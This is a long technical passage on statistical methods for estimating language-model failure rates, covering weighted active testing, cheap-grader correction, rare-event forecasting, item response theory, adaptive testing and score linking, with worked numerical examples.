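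The estimate is the average of weight times loss over the labeled items. For a pass/fail test, the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. If the N − m + 1 items left before draw m are all equally likely to be drawn, the last bracket is zero and the weight is 1. With 1,000 items and 100 labels, the first item drawn gets a weight of 0.55 if it was twice as likely as average to be picked, and 9.1 if it was a tenth as likely. As M approaches N, the weights approach 1, because a fully labeled pool needs no correction.

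If each item's probability of being drawn were exactly proportional to its true loss, a single label would give the right answer, because every item's loss divided by its probability would be the same number. The losses aren't known in advance, so the benefit depends on how well the surrogate predicts them. In tests on image classifiers, Kossen and colleagues needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on two simpler sets of images, and about half as many on the harder CIFAR-100. When they left out the weights, the estimates clearly overstated the model's error.

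Active testing can also do worse than random sampling, as it did when Kossen and colleagues chose test items using a small image classifier's own uncertainty. Such a model can be confidently wrong, and its worst mistakes then have very little chance of being selected. The best surrogate in that experiment was a random forest, which takes less compute and makes different mistakes.

In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation the method requires. Their surrogate was a language model with a few labeled examples in its prompt. They never retrained it, and it could be a tenth of the size of the tested model. Their estimates typically had 25% to 50% less error than estimates from random sampling. These figures are for a loss that penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so the reduction in error may differ for a plain failure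 rate.

Their method failed on one set of film-review sentences when the surrogate was as large as the tested model. Of the 45 sentences with the highest losses, 75% had wrong labels. A good surrogate predicts that the tested model will have a low loss on a mislabeled sentence, so the sentence is unlikely to be selected. If it is selected, it adds a large loss with a large weight to the estimate. Removing the 136 sentences with the highest losses solved the problem, but a third of them had correct labels, so the filter also removed real mistakes by the model.

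Berrada and colleagues also proposed a way to judge the accuracy of an estimate from a single run by repeatedly resampling the weighted losses. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time. The method has no theoretical guarantee because it treats the draws as independent when each one depends on those before it.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, adapted the weights to models that write out full answers, but the adapted method did no better than random sampling on any of the four benchmarks they tried. The surrogate was often confident about questions on which the tested model was unsure, so those questions were rarely sampled. When they were, their large weights dominated the estimate.

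Liu and colleagues therefore had a small surrogate model answer each question ten times, and divided the questions into five groups by how much its answers differed in meaning. The evaluator then samples at random within each group, so all the questions in a group have the same weight. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of MMLU questions, 144 labels gave an estimate as accurate as 200 random ones. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 22 labels matched the accuracy of 30 random ones, with GPT-5.4 Nano as the surrogate for GPT-5.4. Across the four benchmarks, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling.

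The sampling rule helps explain why this method is more stable and saves less than Kossen and colleagues did on images. Each group's sampling rate is proportional to √(p × (1 − p)) + 0.75, where p measures how consistently the surrogate answers the questions in that group. The square root is never more than 0.5, so apart from rounding, no group's rate can be more than about 1.7 times another's, whereas in the example with flagged items, one rate was ten times the other. Better allocation wouldn't have helped much either, because in a detailed test on MMLU-Redux, the method cut the average squared error by 16%, and allocating with perfect knowledge of the variation within each group would have cut it by 17%.

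### Adding a cheap grader's predictions

Many evaluators have a cheap grader, often a language model, that can judge every answer, and experts who can check only some. The cheap grader's average is precise but may be biased. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, correct it with the experts' judgments. Let G be the cheap grade and H the expert grade, and let π now be the chance that an expert checks the answer. For each answer, they calculate:

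G + (H − G) / π if an expert checks it, and G if not

The average of these values is an unbiased estimate of the average expert grade, however inaccurate the cheap grader is, as long as every answer has some chance of being checked. Statisticians call such estimates model-assisted because they use a model's predictions to reduce noise, not to replace the measurements.

Suppose a cheap grader marks 5% of 10,000 answers as failures. Experts check a random 500 and find ten failures that it missed and five false alarms. The grader therefore undercounted failures by five in 500, or one percentage point, so the corrected estimate is 6%. The margin of error is about 1.5 points, compared with 2.1 for the 500 expert grades alone.

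Angelopoulos and colleagues also work out how many answers the experts should check. If every answer has the same chance of a check and the budget is fixed, the best rate is:

best checking rate = √( (cost of G / cost of H) × D / (V − D) )

For pass/fail grades, D is the share of answers on which the two graders disagree, and V is the failure rate times the pass rate. In the example, D is 3% and V is 5.6%. If a cheap grade costs a hundredth as much as an expert grade, experts should check about 11% of the answers.

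The formula applies only while D is sufficiently below V. Otherwise the cheap grader doesn't help, and experts should grade every answer in the sample. This condition is harder to meet when failures are rare. If a model fails 1% of the time, V is also about 1%, so a grader that is wrong about 2% of the answers is useless if experts check all answers at the same rate. It can still help if its errors are concentrated in answers that the evaluator can identify, because experts can then check those more often.

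In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often judges preferred GPT-4's answers to those of Claude 2.1. They reached their target accuracy with about 40% of the budget that the expensive grader would have needed alone. That grader was a language model, so the estimate was unbiased with respect to its judgments, not those of people. They set the checking rates using data they already had from comparisons of other models. The gains were smaller when they had to spend 200 expensive grades on setting those rates. Checking answers more often when the cheap grader was uncertain was usually only a little better than using a uniform rate, because the grader's uncertainty estimates didn't vary much or weren't accurate enough.

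*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines active testing with easily obtained predictions of each item's loss. The method subtracts from each item's loss the amount by which its predicted loss exceeds the average prediction for the pool, so the weights apply to smaller numbers. On two image tasks, random sampling beat the method of Kossen and colleagues, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses badly. With the easily obtained predictions added, active testing beat random sampling in all but one setting, where the two were about equal. The paper also derives confidence intervals, which require a minimum selection probability for every remaining item. Mixing a little uniform sampling into each draw ensures this.

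An evaluator could go further and use predictions in place of all the missing labels, as item response theory can predict a model's results on items it hasn't been tested on. Errors in the predictions then carry over into the estimate. Berrada and colleagues tried this with their low-compute surrogates, and it did much worse than weighting in most cases.

### When weighting cannot help

Weighting cannot correct for items that had no chance of being selected. An evaluator who deletes the items the old model passed, and has no other sample of usage, can conclude only that the successor's overall failure rate is between 1.4% and 94.6%.

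Unknown inclusion probabilities cause a similar problem. In the invented pool, the chance that the screening run keeps a prompt is the older model's failure probability on it, so the correct weights are 50 for an easy prompt and 2 for a hard one. On a fresh run, the older model would fail about 3.6 of the kept easy prompts and 250 of the kept hard ones. The weighted total is 3.6 × 50 + 250 × 2 = 680, which gives the correct rate of 6.8%. But the evaluator doesn't know which prompts are easy. If a prompt fails in the screening run and then passes ten times, its failure probability could be 0.02 or 0.1, so its weight could be 50 or 10. For failures that a red team found by following hunches, evaluators usually can't calculate the inclusion probabilities.

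Weighting can correct for how the test was drawn from the pool, but not for a pool that doesn't represent real use. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam tried to write questions that models would fail, so the share of their attempted questions that models failed doesn't estimate the failure rate on questions from ordinary users. If evaluators know how often users ask about each subject, they can adjust the weights to match, but they still have to assume that the pool's questions on each subject resemble what users ask.

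Weighting also fails when the sample contains no failures. If a model fails on one prompt in 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain no failures, and the estimate will be zero whatever the weights. With zero failures in n independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 / n. For 1,000 runs that is 0.3%, or 300 times the true rate. Shrinkage toward an average can steady the estimate for a small group, but if no group has any failures, the result depends almost entirely on the assumed distribution.

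### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Failures this rare still matter when a model has many users. McAllister Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that events developers never saw in testing are likely to become prominent in deployment. Evaluators can try to forecast these events from more common ones, but this requires assumptions about how rare and common events are related.

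Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability that each query produces an unwanted behavior, which is the item failure probability p. A query that produced only safe answers in testing may still have a p of 0.1% or 1%, which evaluators can measure by running it many times or sometimes calculate from the model's word probabilities. The forecast uses the ten queries with the highest values. It converts each p to a score, −log(−log p), and assumes that in the upper tail the scores follow a straight line:

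log(share of queries with a score above s) = a × s + b

Fitting the line to those ten queries gives a and b. Extending the line gives the values of p to expect in a larger set. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, which predicts this kind of tail under fairly general conditions.

In an invented example with 1,000 queries, the highest probability p of producing the behavior is 1%, and the tenth highest is 0.1%. For simplicity, we draw the line through these two points alone. Moving from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1% multiplies −log p by two thirds, and on a straight line each further tenfold increase in rarity does the same. The worst query in a deployment of 10,000 should then have a p of about 4.6%, and the worst in a deployment of 100,000 about 13%, even though no query in the test had a p above 1%.

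Jones and colleagues tested the method on harmful requests, mostly by measuring the chance of one specific harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest chance among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, compared with 72% across all settings. The average error was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts missed badly. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. In a smaller test that counted any useful harmful answer, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would get such an answer in more than half of its attempts.

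The forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Attackers break this assumption when they adapt to the model, and so may ordinary users who find new uses for it. Each line is fitted to only ten queries, so the result also depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test. The experiments covered deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, far short of the billions of queries a popular model may receive. A set of saved failures can't replace the random sample, because the line depends on what share of all queries lies above each score.

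*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes forecasting when failures will appear at scale from estimating the probability of one rare event. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) address the second problem in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They start with a model and a version trained further to avoid a particular failure. They reverse the change that the extra training made to the probability of each possible next word, and exaggerate the reversal until the failure is common enough to count. Then they measure how fast the logarithm of the failure rate changes with the strength of the reversal, and use that slope to extrapolate back to the safer version's failure rate.

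In the main example, 2,000 ordinary answers typically contained no failures, while 1,024 answers from an amplified version contained 124. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method could estimate rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 from around 1,000 labeled answers, where direct sampling can take hundreds of thousands. It assumes that the slope is about the same where failures are common as where they are rare.

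Reichherzer and colleagues also tried inverse-probability weighting on the amplified answers. This technique, also known as importance sampling, weights each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the amplified one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the altered model seldom produces a kind of failure that the original produces, the weights for that kind become extremely large and the estimate can collapse, much as one unflagged failure could swing the estimate in the earlier example. Reichherzer and colleagues saw large errors of this sort on longer pieces of code, where failures took several forms and amplification didn't always reproduce them all.

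In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and periodically shift the budget toward unfinished answers that seem likely to end in the failure. They identify these answers using the model's internal activity, while the amplification method needs the full word probabilities of both the original and altered models. Outside evaluators of a closed model usually have access to neither.

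## Item response theory and computerized adaptive testing

Weighting can estimate how often one model fails across a pool of items. It is less useful for comparing two models that answered different questions, because 60% on a hard test may be a better result than 80% on an easy one. Item response theory (IRT) deals with this by placing item difficulty and test-taker ability on one scale. An evaluator can then use a model's earlier answers to choose its next question, as computerized exams for people do, without distorting the estimate of its ability. Keeping only the questions the model failed can distort that estimate.

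### The two-parameter model

The most common version of IRT gives the chance of a correct answer as:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its *discrimination*, which controls how sharply the item separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. When θ equals b, the chance of success is 50%. A test-taker one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if a is 1 and 88% of the time if a is 2. The units are arbitrary, and analysts often set them so that ability has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across test-takers. If all items have the same discrimination, the formula becomes the Rasch model.

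In *calibration*, evaluators collect other test-takers' answers and find the values of a and b for each item that make those answers most probable. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, calibrated six benchmarks using the answers of 102 language models from a public leaderboard. They left out the six models they planned to test and those models' close relatives. After calibration, the item values stay fixed while a new model takes the test.

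In an invented example, a new model answers three calibrated items:

| Item | Discrimination (a) | Difficulty (b) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Right |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Wrong |

For any value of the ability θ, we can calculate the probability of these three answers. If θ is 0, the three results have probabilities of 0.73, 0.50 and 0.88, and their product is 0.32. The product is 0.37 if θ is 0.5 and 0.10 if θ is 2. This product, called the likelihood, is highest when θ is about 0.52, which is the maximum likelihood estimate of the model's ability.

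If the model had answered all three items correctly, the likelihood would keep rising with θ and the estimate would be infinite. Most systems avoid this by adding a prior, an assumption made before the test about which abilities are plausible. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which applies adaptive testing to medical benchmarks, uses a prior for this reason.

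### An adaptive test, step by step

Some items tell us more than others about a given model. The usual measure is Fisher information:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

An item's information is highest when P is 0.5, and close to zero when the model is almost certain to pass or fail. The information from different items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. In the example, the total for the three items is 1.18, so the standard error is 0.92 and the estimate is still very imprecise.

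An adaptive test repeats these steps:

1. Start from a provisional ability, often the average of the calibration group.
2. Calculate the information that each unused item would provide at that ability, and choose the item with the most.
3. Run the model on the item and score the answer.
4. Estimate the ability again from all the answers so far.
5. Stop when the budget runs out or the standard error is small enough.

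Suppose three items remain in the example. The first has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0.5, and would provide 0.25 units of information. The second has the same difficulty but a discrimination of 2, and would provide 1.00. The third has a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 2.5. The model would almost certainly fail it, so it would provide only 0.07. The test therefore uses the second item. If the model gets it right, the ability estimate rises to 0.96, and if not, it falls to about zero. The standard error drops to 0.69 or 0.78.

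The number of questions the stopping rule saves can vary widely over a model's training. Hofmann and colleagues tested models at many points during training and tried stopping once the standard error was smaller than the average gap between neighboring models on the leaderboard. One model needed about 20 HellaSwag questions early in training and more than 80 halfway through.

The share of correct answers in an adaptive test is almost useless for comparing models, because the test gives stronger models harder questions. A strong model and a weak one may both get about half of their questions right.

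### Why adaptive selection doesn't bias the estimate

Computerized adaptive testing can safely use the same results to select items and to measure the model, because it chooses each item using only earlier responses, all of which are included in the ability estimate. This holds even though the method appears to break the rule against using the same results for both purposes.

Let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be the model's answers. The test chooses the second item after seeing u₁, and the third after seeing u₁ and u₂. Write C₂ and C₃ for the chances that the selection rule makes those choices. The probability of the whole record is:

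P(u₁ | θ) × C₂(u₁) × P(u₂ | θ) × C₃(u₁, u₂) × P(u₃ | θ)

The selection rule uses the answers but not θ, so C₂ and C₃ are the same whatever the model's true ability. They multiply the likelihood by a constant, which doesn't change its shape or where it peaks. The ability estimate is therefore the same as if the evaluator had fixed these three items in advance and received the same answers.

This is a case of a general principle that Donald Rubin published in 1976. Analysts can ignore the process that left some data missing if it depended only on data they have and if it carries no other information about the quantity they want to estimate. Mislevy and Wu (1996), in *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation*, used Rubin's concepts to examine when these conditions hold for adaptive tests, time limits, skipped questions and tests that let people choose their tasks.

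The principle applies to methods based on the likelihood, with or without a prior, but not to raw percentages. It doesn't guarantee that the estimate from a short test will be right on average, and it holds only if the analyst keeps every answer that influenced the selection.

Jewsbury, Lu and van Rijn, in *A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection*, distinguish this *internal* selection from *external* selection, which uses information from outside the test, such as a student's level of education. An evaluator who gives hard items only to large models and easy items only to small ones is using external selection. If the evaluator then calibrates the items from the answers, the analysis must allow the two groups to have different average abilities. In the paper's simulations, ignoring the groups biased the item values under external selection. Under internal selection,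 ignoring the route each test-taker had followed was correct, and treating the routes as separate groups caused bias.

The adaptive rule above always picks the most informative item, whereas active testing draws items at random with known probabilities. Inverse-probability weights therefore can't recover the overall failure rate from an adaptive test, and the estimate depends on the IRT model being right.

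### Why saved failures are different

When an evaluator keeps only a model's failures, whether an item stays depends on the answer to that same item. For an item with a chance of success P, the chance that the model fails and the item is kept is 1 − P, and the chance that the item is kept is also 1 − P. So:

P(the screening answer is wrong | the item was kept) = (1 − P) / (1 − P) = 1

Whatever the value of θ, the screening answers on the kept items are certain to be wrong, so they contain no information about ability beyond what the selection reveals. An evaluator who also has the results for the items the model passed can analyze the full set of screening answers as usual.

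Treating the saved failures as ordinary answers makes the ability estimate too low. A model with a true ability of 0 should fail about five of ten items that each have a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. If the evaluator analyzes only those five failures, using a standard normal prior, the estimated ability is −1.18, which implies a 24% chance of success on each item instead of 50%. The error grows with more data of this kind. With 20 items and ten failures, the estimate falls to −1.63.

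Fresh answers to the kept items can be usable, even though the items were selected because the same model failed them. If the model's chance of success depends only on its ability and the item's calibrated values, and luck doesn't carry over between runs, then failing an item once doesn't change the model's chance of passing it next time. The ordinary likelihood therefore applies to the fresh answers. The kept items are harder than average, but their difficulty values already account for that.

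For this to work, the item difficulties must be estimated from models other than the construction model. Suppose that ten equally able models, including the construction model, each pass an item half the time. On the items that the construction model failed, an average of 4.5 of the ten models pass. Calibrating with those ten answers makes these items look about 0.2 units harder than they are, so a model that later takes the test looks better than it is. With a hundred calibration models, the effect is about a tenth as large.

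Model-item interaction must also be negligible, which is a much stronger assumption. In another invented case, a model with an ability of 0 faces items with a difficulty of 0. Half of them suit it unusually well, and it passes those 73% of the time. The other half suit it badly, and it passes those 27% of the time. Nearly three quarters of its failures will therefore come from the second half. On a fresh run of the items it failed, it will pass 39%, and IRT will estimate its ability as −0.43 instead of 0. Perfect difficulty values won't correct this error, because they describe how hard the items are for models in general.

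Ordinary calibration data can't show how large this problem is, because it usually contains only one answer per model per item. A P of 0.5 might mean that each model of that ability passes half the time, or that half of those models always pass and the rest always fail, and the calibration table would look the same either way. In the second case, a model that failed an item during screening will fail it on every fresh run.

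The evaluator can check by estimating ability twice, once from fresh answers to the kept items and once from answers to a random sample of the pool. If the first estimate is clearly lower, the interaction is too large to ignore. Published results suggest that this will often happen. In the two-parameter model, if every item has a positive discrimination, the more able of two language models has a better chance of answering each item correctly. A single pair of ability scores therefore can't explain why RoBERTa beat BERT on ordinary test items but lost to it in the third round of Adversarial NLI, whose items had been built against RoBERTa models.

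### From tinyBenchmarks to Fluid Benchmarking

Interest in IRT for language models has mostly come from the cost of large benchmarks. An influential early method, tinyBenchmarks, which Polo and colleagues published in 2024, fits an IRT model to leaderboard results and picks a small representative set of questions, such as 100 of the roughly 14,000 in MMLU. The set is the same for every model, so the test is not adaptive. To estimate the score on the full benchmark, the method combines a weighted average of the answers with a prediction for the questions it didn't ask:

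predicted score = (correct answers + sum of P over the questions not asked) / total number of questions

Hofmann and colleagues' method, Fluid Benchmarking, uses the adaptive procedure described above. To test whether it measures ability and not just performance on one set of questions, they used models' results on one benchmark to predict the models' ranks on another that tests similar skills. The table shows how many places the predicted ranks were off by, on average.

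| Questions per benchmark | Random questions, raw accuracy | Random questions, IRT ability | Adaptive questions, IRT ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from scoring the answers with IRT, but adaptive selection matters more for reducing noise. With 100 questions, a measure of how erratically scores moved during training fell from 19.8 for raw accuracy to 17.8 for IRT with random questions and 6.1 for the adaptive test. tinyBenchmarks predicted ranks fairly well (an error of 9.8 places) but was noisier than random sampling, at 30.5.

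The adaptive tests also avoided questions with wrong answer keys. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabeled questions on average, while an adaptive set contained 0.01. Stronger models are only slightly more likely than weaker ones to be marked correct on a mislabeled question, so its discrimination is low and the test seldom chooses it. By contrast, selecting questions that a model got wrong collects mislabeled ones.

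### Predicting difficulty from the text

Calibration requires many models to answer every question, which can take more work than the adaptive test saves. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) reduce this work by predicting a question's difficulty from its wording, a method they call amortized calibration. A language model turns each question into a list of numbers, and a linear formula converts those numbers into a difficulty. On data from 172 models and 22 datasets, the predicted difficulties fitted the models' answers about as well as difficulties calibrated in the usual way.

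This also helps an evaluator working with saved failures. If the formula was fitted to other questions and other models, its predictions can't contain luck from the screening run. But it predicts difficulty for models in general, so weaknesses specific to the tested model remain a problem.

Truong and colleagues report that adaptive testing reached a set level of reliability with 53% fewer questions on average than random selection, and up to 86% fewer in some cases. These figures come from simulated test-takers, each described by a single ability score. Real models have strengths and weaknesses that one number can't capture, so the reduction may be smaller for them.

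Another of their comparisons favors IRT by design. They used a model's answers to 50 questions to predict which of 50 other questions it would get right. IRT scored 0.78 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. The model's average score also got 0.5, because an average assigns every question the same chance of a correct answer. The result shows that knowing each question's difficulty helps, not that 50 questions are too few for a useful average.

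### Safety benchmarks and a production agent

Two studies from 2026 show how much the savings depend on the benchmark. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as a correct answer. They repeatedly held out ten models, calibrated the items on the others, and compared the ranking from a short adaptive test with that from the full benchmark.

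On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts, six adaptively chosen prompts gave a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random ones. On Anthropic's set of red-teaming prompts, 51 adaptive prompts reached 0.91 and 51 random ones reached 0.78. But random selection did just as well on HarmBench and better on SafetyBench, where it reached 0.90 with about 556 questions while the adaptive test was still at 0.82 after more than 3,000.

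A correlation of 0.91 means that the short test puts ten models in roughly the right order. Its six prompts can check only a few of AIR-Bench's 314 risk categories, so the correlation doesn't show that they can replace the benchmark for other purposes.

She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied a case where the calibration data came from the system under test. Their data-analysis agent has tens of thousands of monthly users, and its developers repeatedly test it on 519 questions, which takes about three hours per run. She and Lin calibrated the questions on 287 runs from the first 28 days and tried to predict the full scores of 287 later runs. For the adaptive tests they used the prediction formula above, because the raw pass rate on questions chosen for their information can differ from the pass rate on the full benchmark. The table shows the average error in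 percentage points.

| Method | 100 questions | 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 2.94 | 1.79 |
| Fixed set covering all levels of difficulty | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| Adaptive, Rasch model | 2.92 | 1.37 |
| Adaptive, several abilities | 1.97 | 1.03 |

Adaptive testing with 100 questions was no better than random selection when the model assumed a single ability. It was the most accurate method when the model allowed several abilities, but She and Lin deployed the fixed set because it was simpler to run. More elaborate ways of choosing a fixed set, adapted from tinyBenchmarks, did worse than random selection at 200 questions. She and Lin suggest that repeated runs of one agent vary too little to calibrate several values per question reliably.

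### Judging adversarial items with AdvScore

IRT can also help to judge a test whose items were built to defeat models. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, argue that a good adversarial question should be easier for people than for models, and should not be merely ambiguous. They fit one IRT model to people's and language models' answers, and calculate for each question:

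AdvScore = margin / (1 + disagreement) × (1 + discriminability)

The margin is the predicted chance that skilled people answer correctly minus the predicted chance that skilled models do, where "skilled" means above the group's average. Disagreement measures how much the predicted chances vary among the most skilled people. Discriminability comes from the total area under the question's information curve. In the two-parameter model that area equals a, so discriminability is 1 − exp(−a).

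Sung and colleagues compared four question sets using the answers of ten models, the newest of which were from the GPT-4 and Llama 3 generation:

| Dataset | Margin | Discriminability | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

Sung and colleagues built AdvQA themselves and used AdvScore to reward its question writers, so its first place is partly a result of how they built it. The negative scores are more informative. Bamboogle's two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the second-largest US state by area, were designed to be hard for models, but the skilled models now do better on them than the skilled people. When Sung and colleagues recalculated the scores year by year, they found that Bamboogle and FM2 had been negative since 2022 and that TrickMe had fallen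 sharply from first place in 2020.

AdvScore works better for whole datasets than for single questions. If all discriminations are positive, the group with the higher ability has a higher predicted chance of answering each question correctly, so the margin has the same sign throughout the dataset and the model can't represent one question that favors people and another that favors models. An ambiguous question tends to have a discrimination near zero, which gives all the experts nearly the same predicted chance, so the formula's measure of their disagreement is low. Such a question still gets a low score, but only because its margin is also close to zero.

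### How selection exploits calibration error

Adaptive selection is harmless when the item parameters are correct, but evaluators only have estimates. Information rises with the square of the discrimination parameter *a*, so an item whose discrimination is overestimated by chance looks more informative than it is, and the test is more likely to choose it, which is a form of winner's curse. Van der Linden and Glas point out in *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing* that adaptive testing, like any method that selects the best subset of uncertain quantities, is likely to take advantage of estimation error.

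*Robust Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Veldkamp and Verschoor, 2019) describes a simulated pool of 100 identical items calibrated with small errors. Choosing the ten that looked most informative overstated the test's information by 20%.

Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, measured the effect in simulations based on a test of English grammar. When items were calibrated on 500 test-takers, 20-question adaptive tests overstated their information by about 30% over a wide range of abilities, and by almost 40% at worst. With 1,000 test-takers, the overstatement was 12% to 24%. It also grew as the item bank became larger relative to the test's length. The ability estimates remained almost unbiased, so the main error was in their stated precision. Overstating the information by 40% makes the reported standard error about 15% too small, so a test that stops at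 a target standard error will stop too soon.

Language model evaluations are more exposed on both counts. Fluid Benchmarking used 102 calibration models. Choosing six of AIR-Bench's 5,694 prompts means almost a thousand candidates for each one used, compared with about 39 in Olea and colleagues' larger pool. For SafetyBench, Spagliardi and colleagues had only 19 models with which to calibrate 11,435 questions, which may help explain why random selection did better. Another possible reason is that the information rule picked too many questions of similar difficulty. A fixed set chosen by a related rule also reached only 0.82, but this rose to 0.91 when the set had to cover all levels of difficulty.

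One remedy is to calibrate every item twice on separate groups of test-takers, using the first set of values to choose items and the second to estimate ability. This is sample splitting again, and when there are few models to split, each calibration has little data. Choosing items only by how well their difficulty matches the current ability estimate removes most of the overstatement, because it ignores the discrimination parameter a. However, Olea and colleagues found that it also made the ability estimates less accurate. Veldkamp and Verschoor instead subtract an allowance for error from the information values of the most informative items. In their simulations, the effect was smaller than they had expected.

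### Few models, several abilities and related items

The number of calibration models also limits how detailed the IRT model can be. Truong and colleagues found that adding a discrimination parameter, and then a guessing parameter, did not improve on the Rasch model, probably because they had too few test-takers. Related models share many errors, so a hundred of them provide less evidence than a hundred unrelated test-takers. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that item values reflect the calibration models and are not fixed properties of the items.

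Evidence is mixed on whether one ability is enough to describe a model. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results when they used several abilities, while She and Lin got better ones. Truong and colleagues predicted answers somewhat better when each model had a separate ability for each dataset. Safety tests probably involve more than one ability, since a model may refuse direct requests for help with violence and still follow instructions hidden in a document. A single score then depends on which kind of item the adaptive test selects more often. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) chooses items by how much they are expected to reduce uncertainty about several abilities at once, but each added ability requires calibrating more values.

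IRT also assumes that a model's answers to different items are independent, given its ability. Questions about the same passage often violate this assumption, and so do the variations in Humanity's First Exam, which come in groups of four. If a model always passes or fails all four together, they contain only as much information as one question, but the likelihood is calculated as if they were four independent questions, so the reported standard error is half what it should be.

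A new model can also be better than any used for calibration. Hofmann and colleagues note that questions that every calibration model failed all get essentially the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test will quickly give a stronger model those questions, but their difficulty estimates won't distinguish the harder ones from the easier ones. Hofmann and colleagues recommend recalibrating regularly with newer models.

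A test built from questions that models failed can have this problem from the start. If all the available models fail a question, their answers don't show whether it is slightly too hard, is far too hard, or has a wrong answer key. Truong and colleagues removed questions that every model had answered alike, and Spagliardi and colleagues removed questions that nearly every model had answered alike. A test built from failures may need answers from later models, or from models outside the panel, before IRT can be used to estimate much about its items.

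### Why an ability score is not a failure rate

We can't convert an ability of 1 into a failure rate without knowing which items the model will face. With a discrimination of 1, a model of that ability fails 12% of items with a difficulty of −1 and 50% of items with a difficulty of 1. Its overall failure rate is about 16% if 90% of users' questions are of the easier kind, and about 31% if half are. To calculate this rate for real use, an evaluator has to average 1 − P over a representative pool of items, all with calibrated difficulties. She and Lin could predict scores to within about one percentage point because the scores were for the rest of the same benchmark.

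Differences in ability can also look larger or smaller than the corresponding differences in failures. On the Anthropic red-teaming prompts, 67 of the 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time, but their abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues see this as an advantage, since the ability scale separates models with similar raw scores. The difference between safety scores of 95.7% and 99.9% is indeed large, at about 43 unsafe responses per thousand compared with one. But models at the top of the scale have very few failures, so a single changed answer can greatly change a model's estimated ability.

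The formula is least reliable for the rare failures that matter most in a widely used system. It implies that the failure rate on any item approaches zero as ability rises. With a discrimination of 1, a model whose ability is seven units above an item's difficulty should fail it about once in 1,100 attempts. If the model also slips on one answer in a hundred, regardless of difficulty, its real failure rate on that item is more than ten times as high.

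## Shared anchor items and checks for items biased against one model

A model's ability score also depends on which other models took the test. The zero and unit of each calibration's scale are set using those models' answers, so a score of 1 among weak models may indicate less ability than a score of 0 among strong ones. Testing programs for people face this problem whenever they issue a new version of an exam, and they solve it by putting some of the same questions, called *anchor items*, in both versions.

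### Linking and equating

*Linking* puts results from different tests on one scale. *Equating* is a stricter kind of linking for versions of a test built to the same plan. It adjusts the scores so that it shouldn't matter which version someone took.

The anchors are identical in both versions, so if their estimated difficulties differ overall, the difference should come from the two scales. In an invented example, a new test includes three items from an old one:

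| Anchor | Difficulty on the old scale | Difficulty on the new scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

To convert new values to the old scale, we need a stretch S and a shift T:

old value = S × new value + T

The *mean-sigma* method chooses S and T so that the anchors have the same mean and standard deviation on both scales. The standard deviations are 0.99 and 0.82, so S is 1.21. The means are 0.5 and 0, so T is 0.5. A model with an ability of 1 on the new scale therefore has an ability of 1.71 on the old one.

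The *mean-mean* method finds S by dividing the anchors' average discrimination on the new scale by their average on the old one. If those averages are 1.2 and 1.0, S is 1.2 and the converted ability is 1.70. In the Rasch model all items have the same discrimination, so S is usually fixed at 1 and only the shift has to be estimated.

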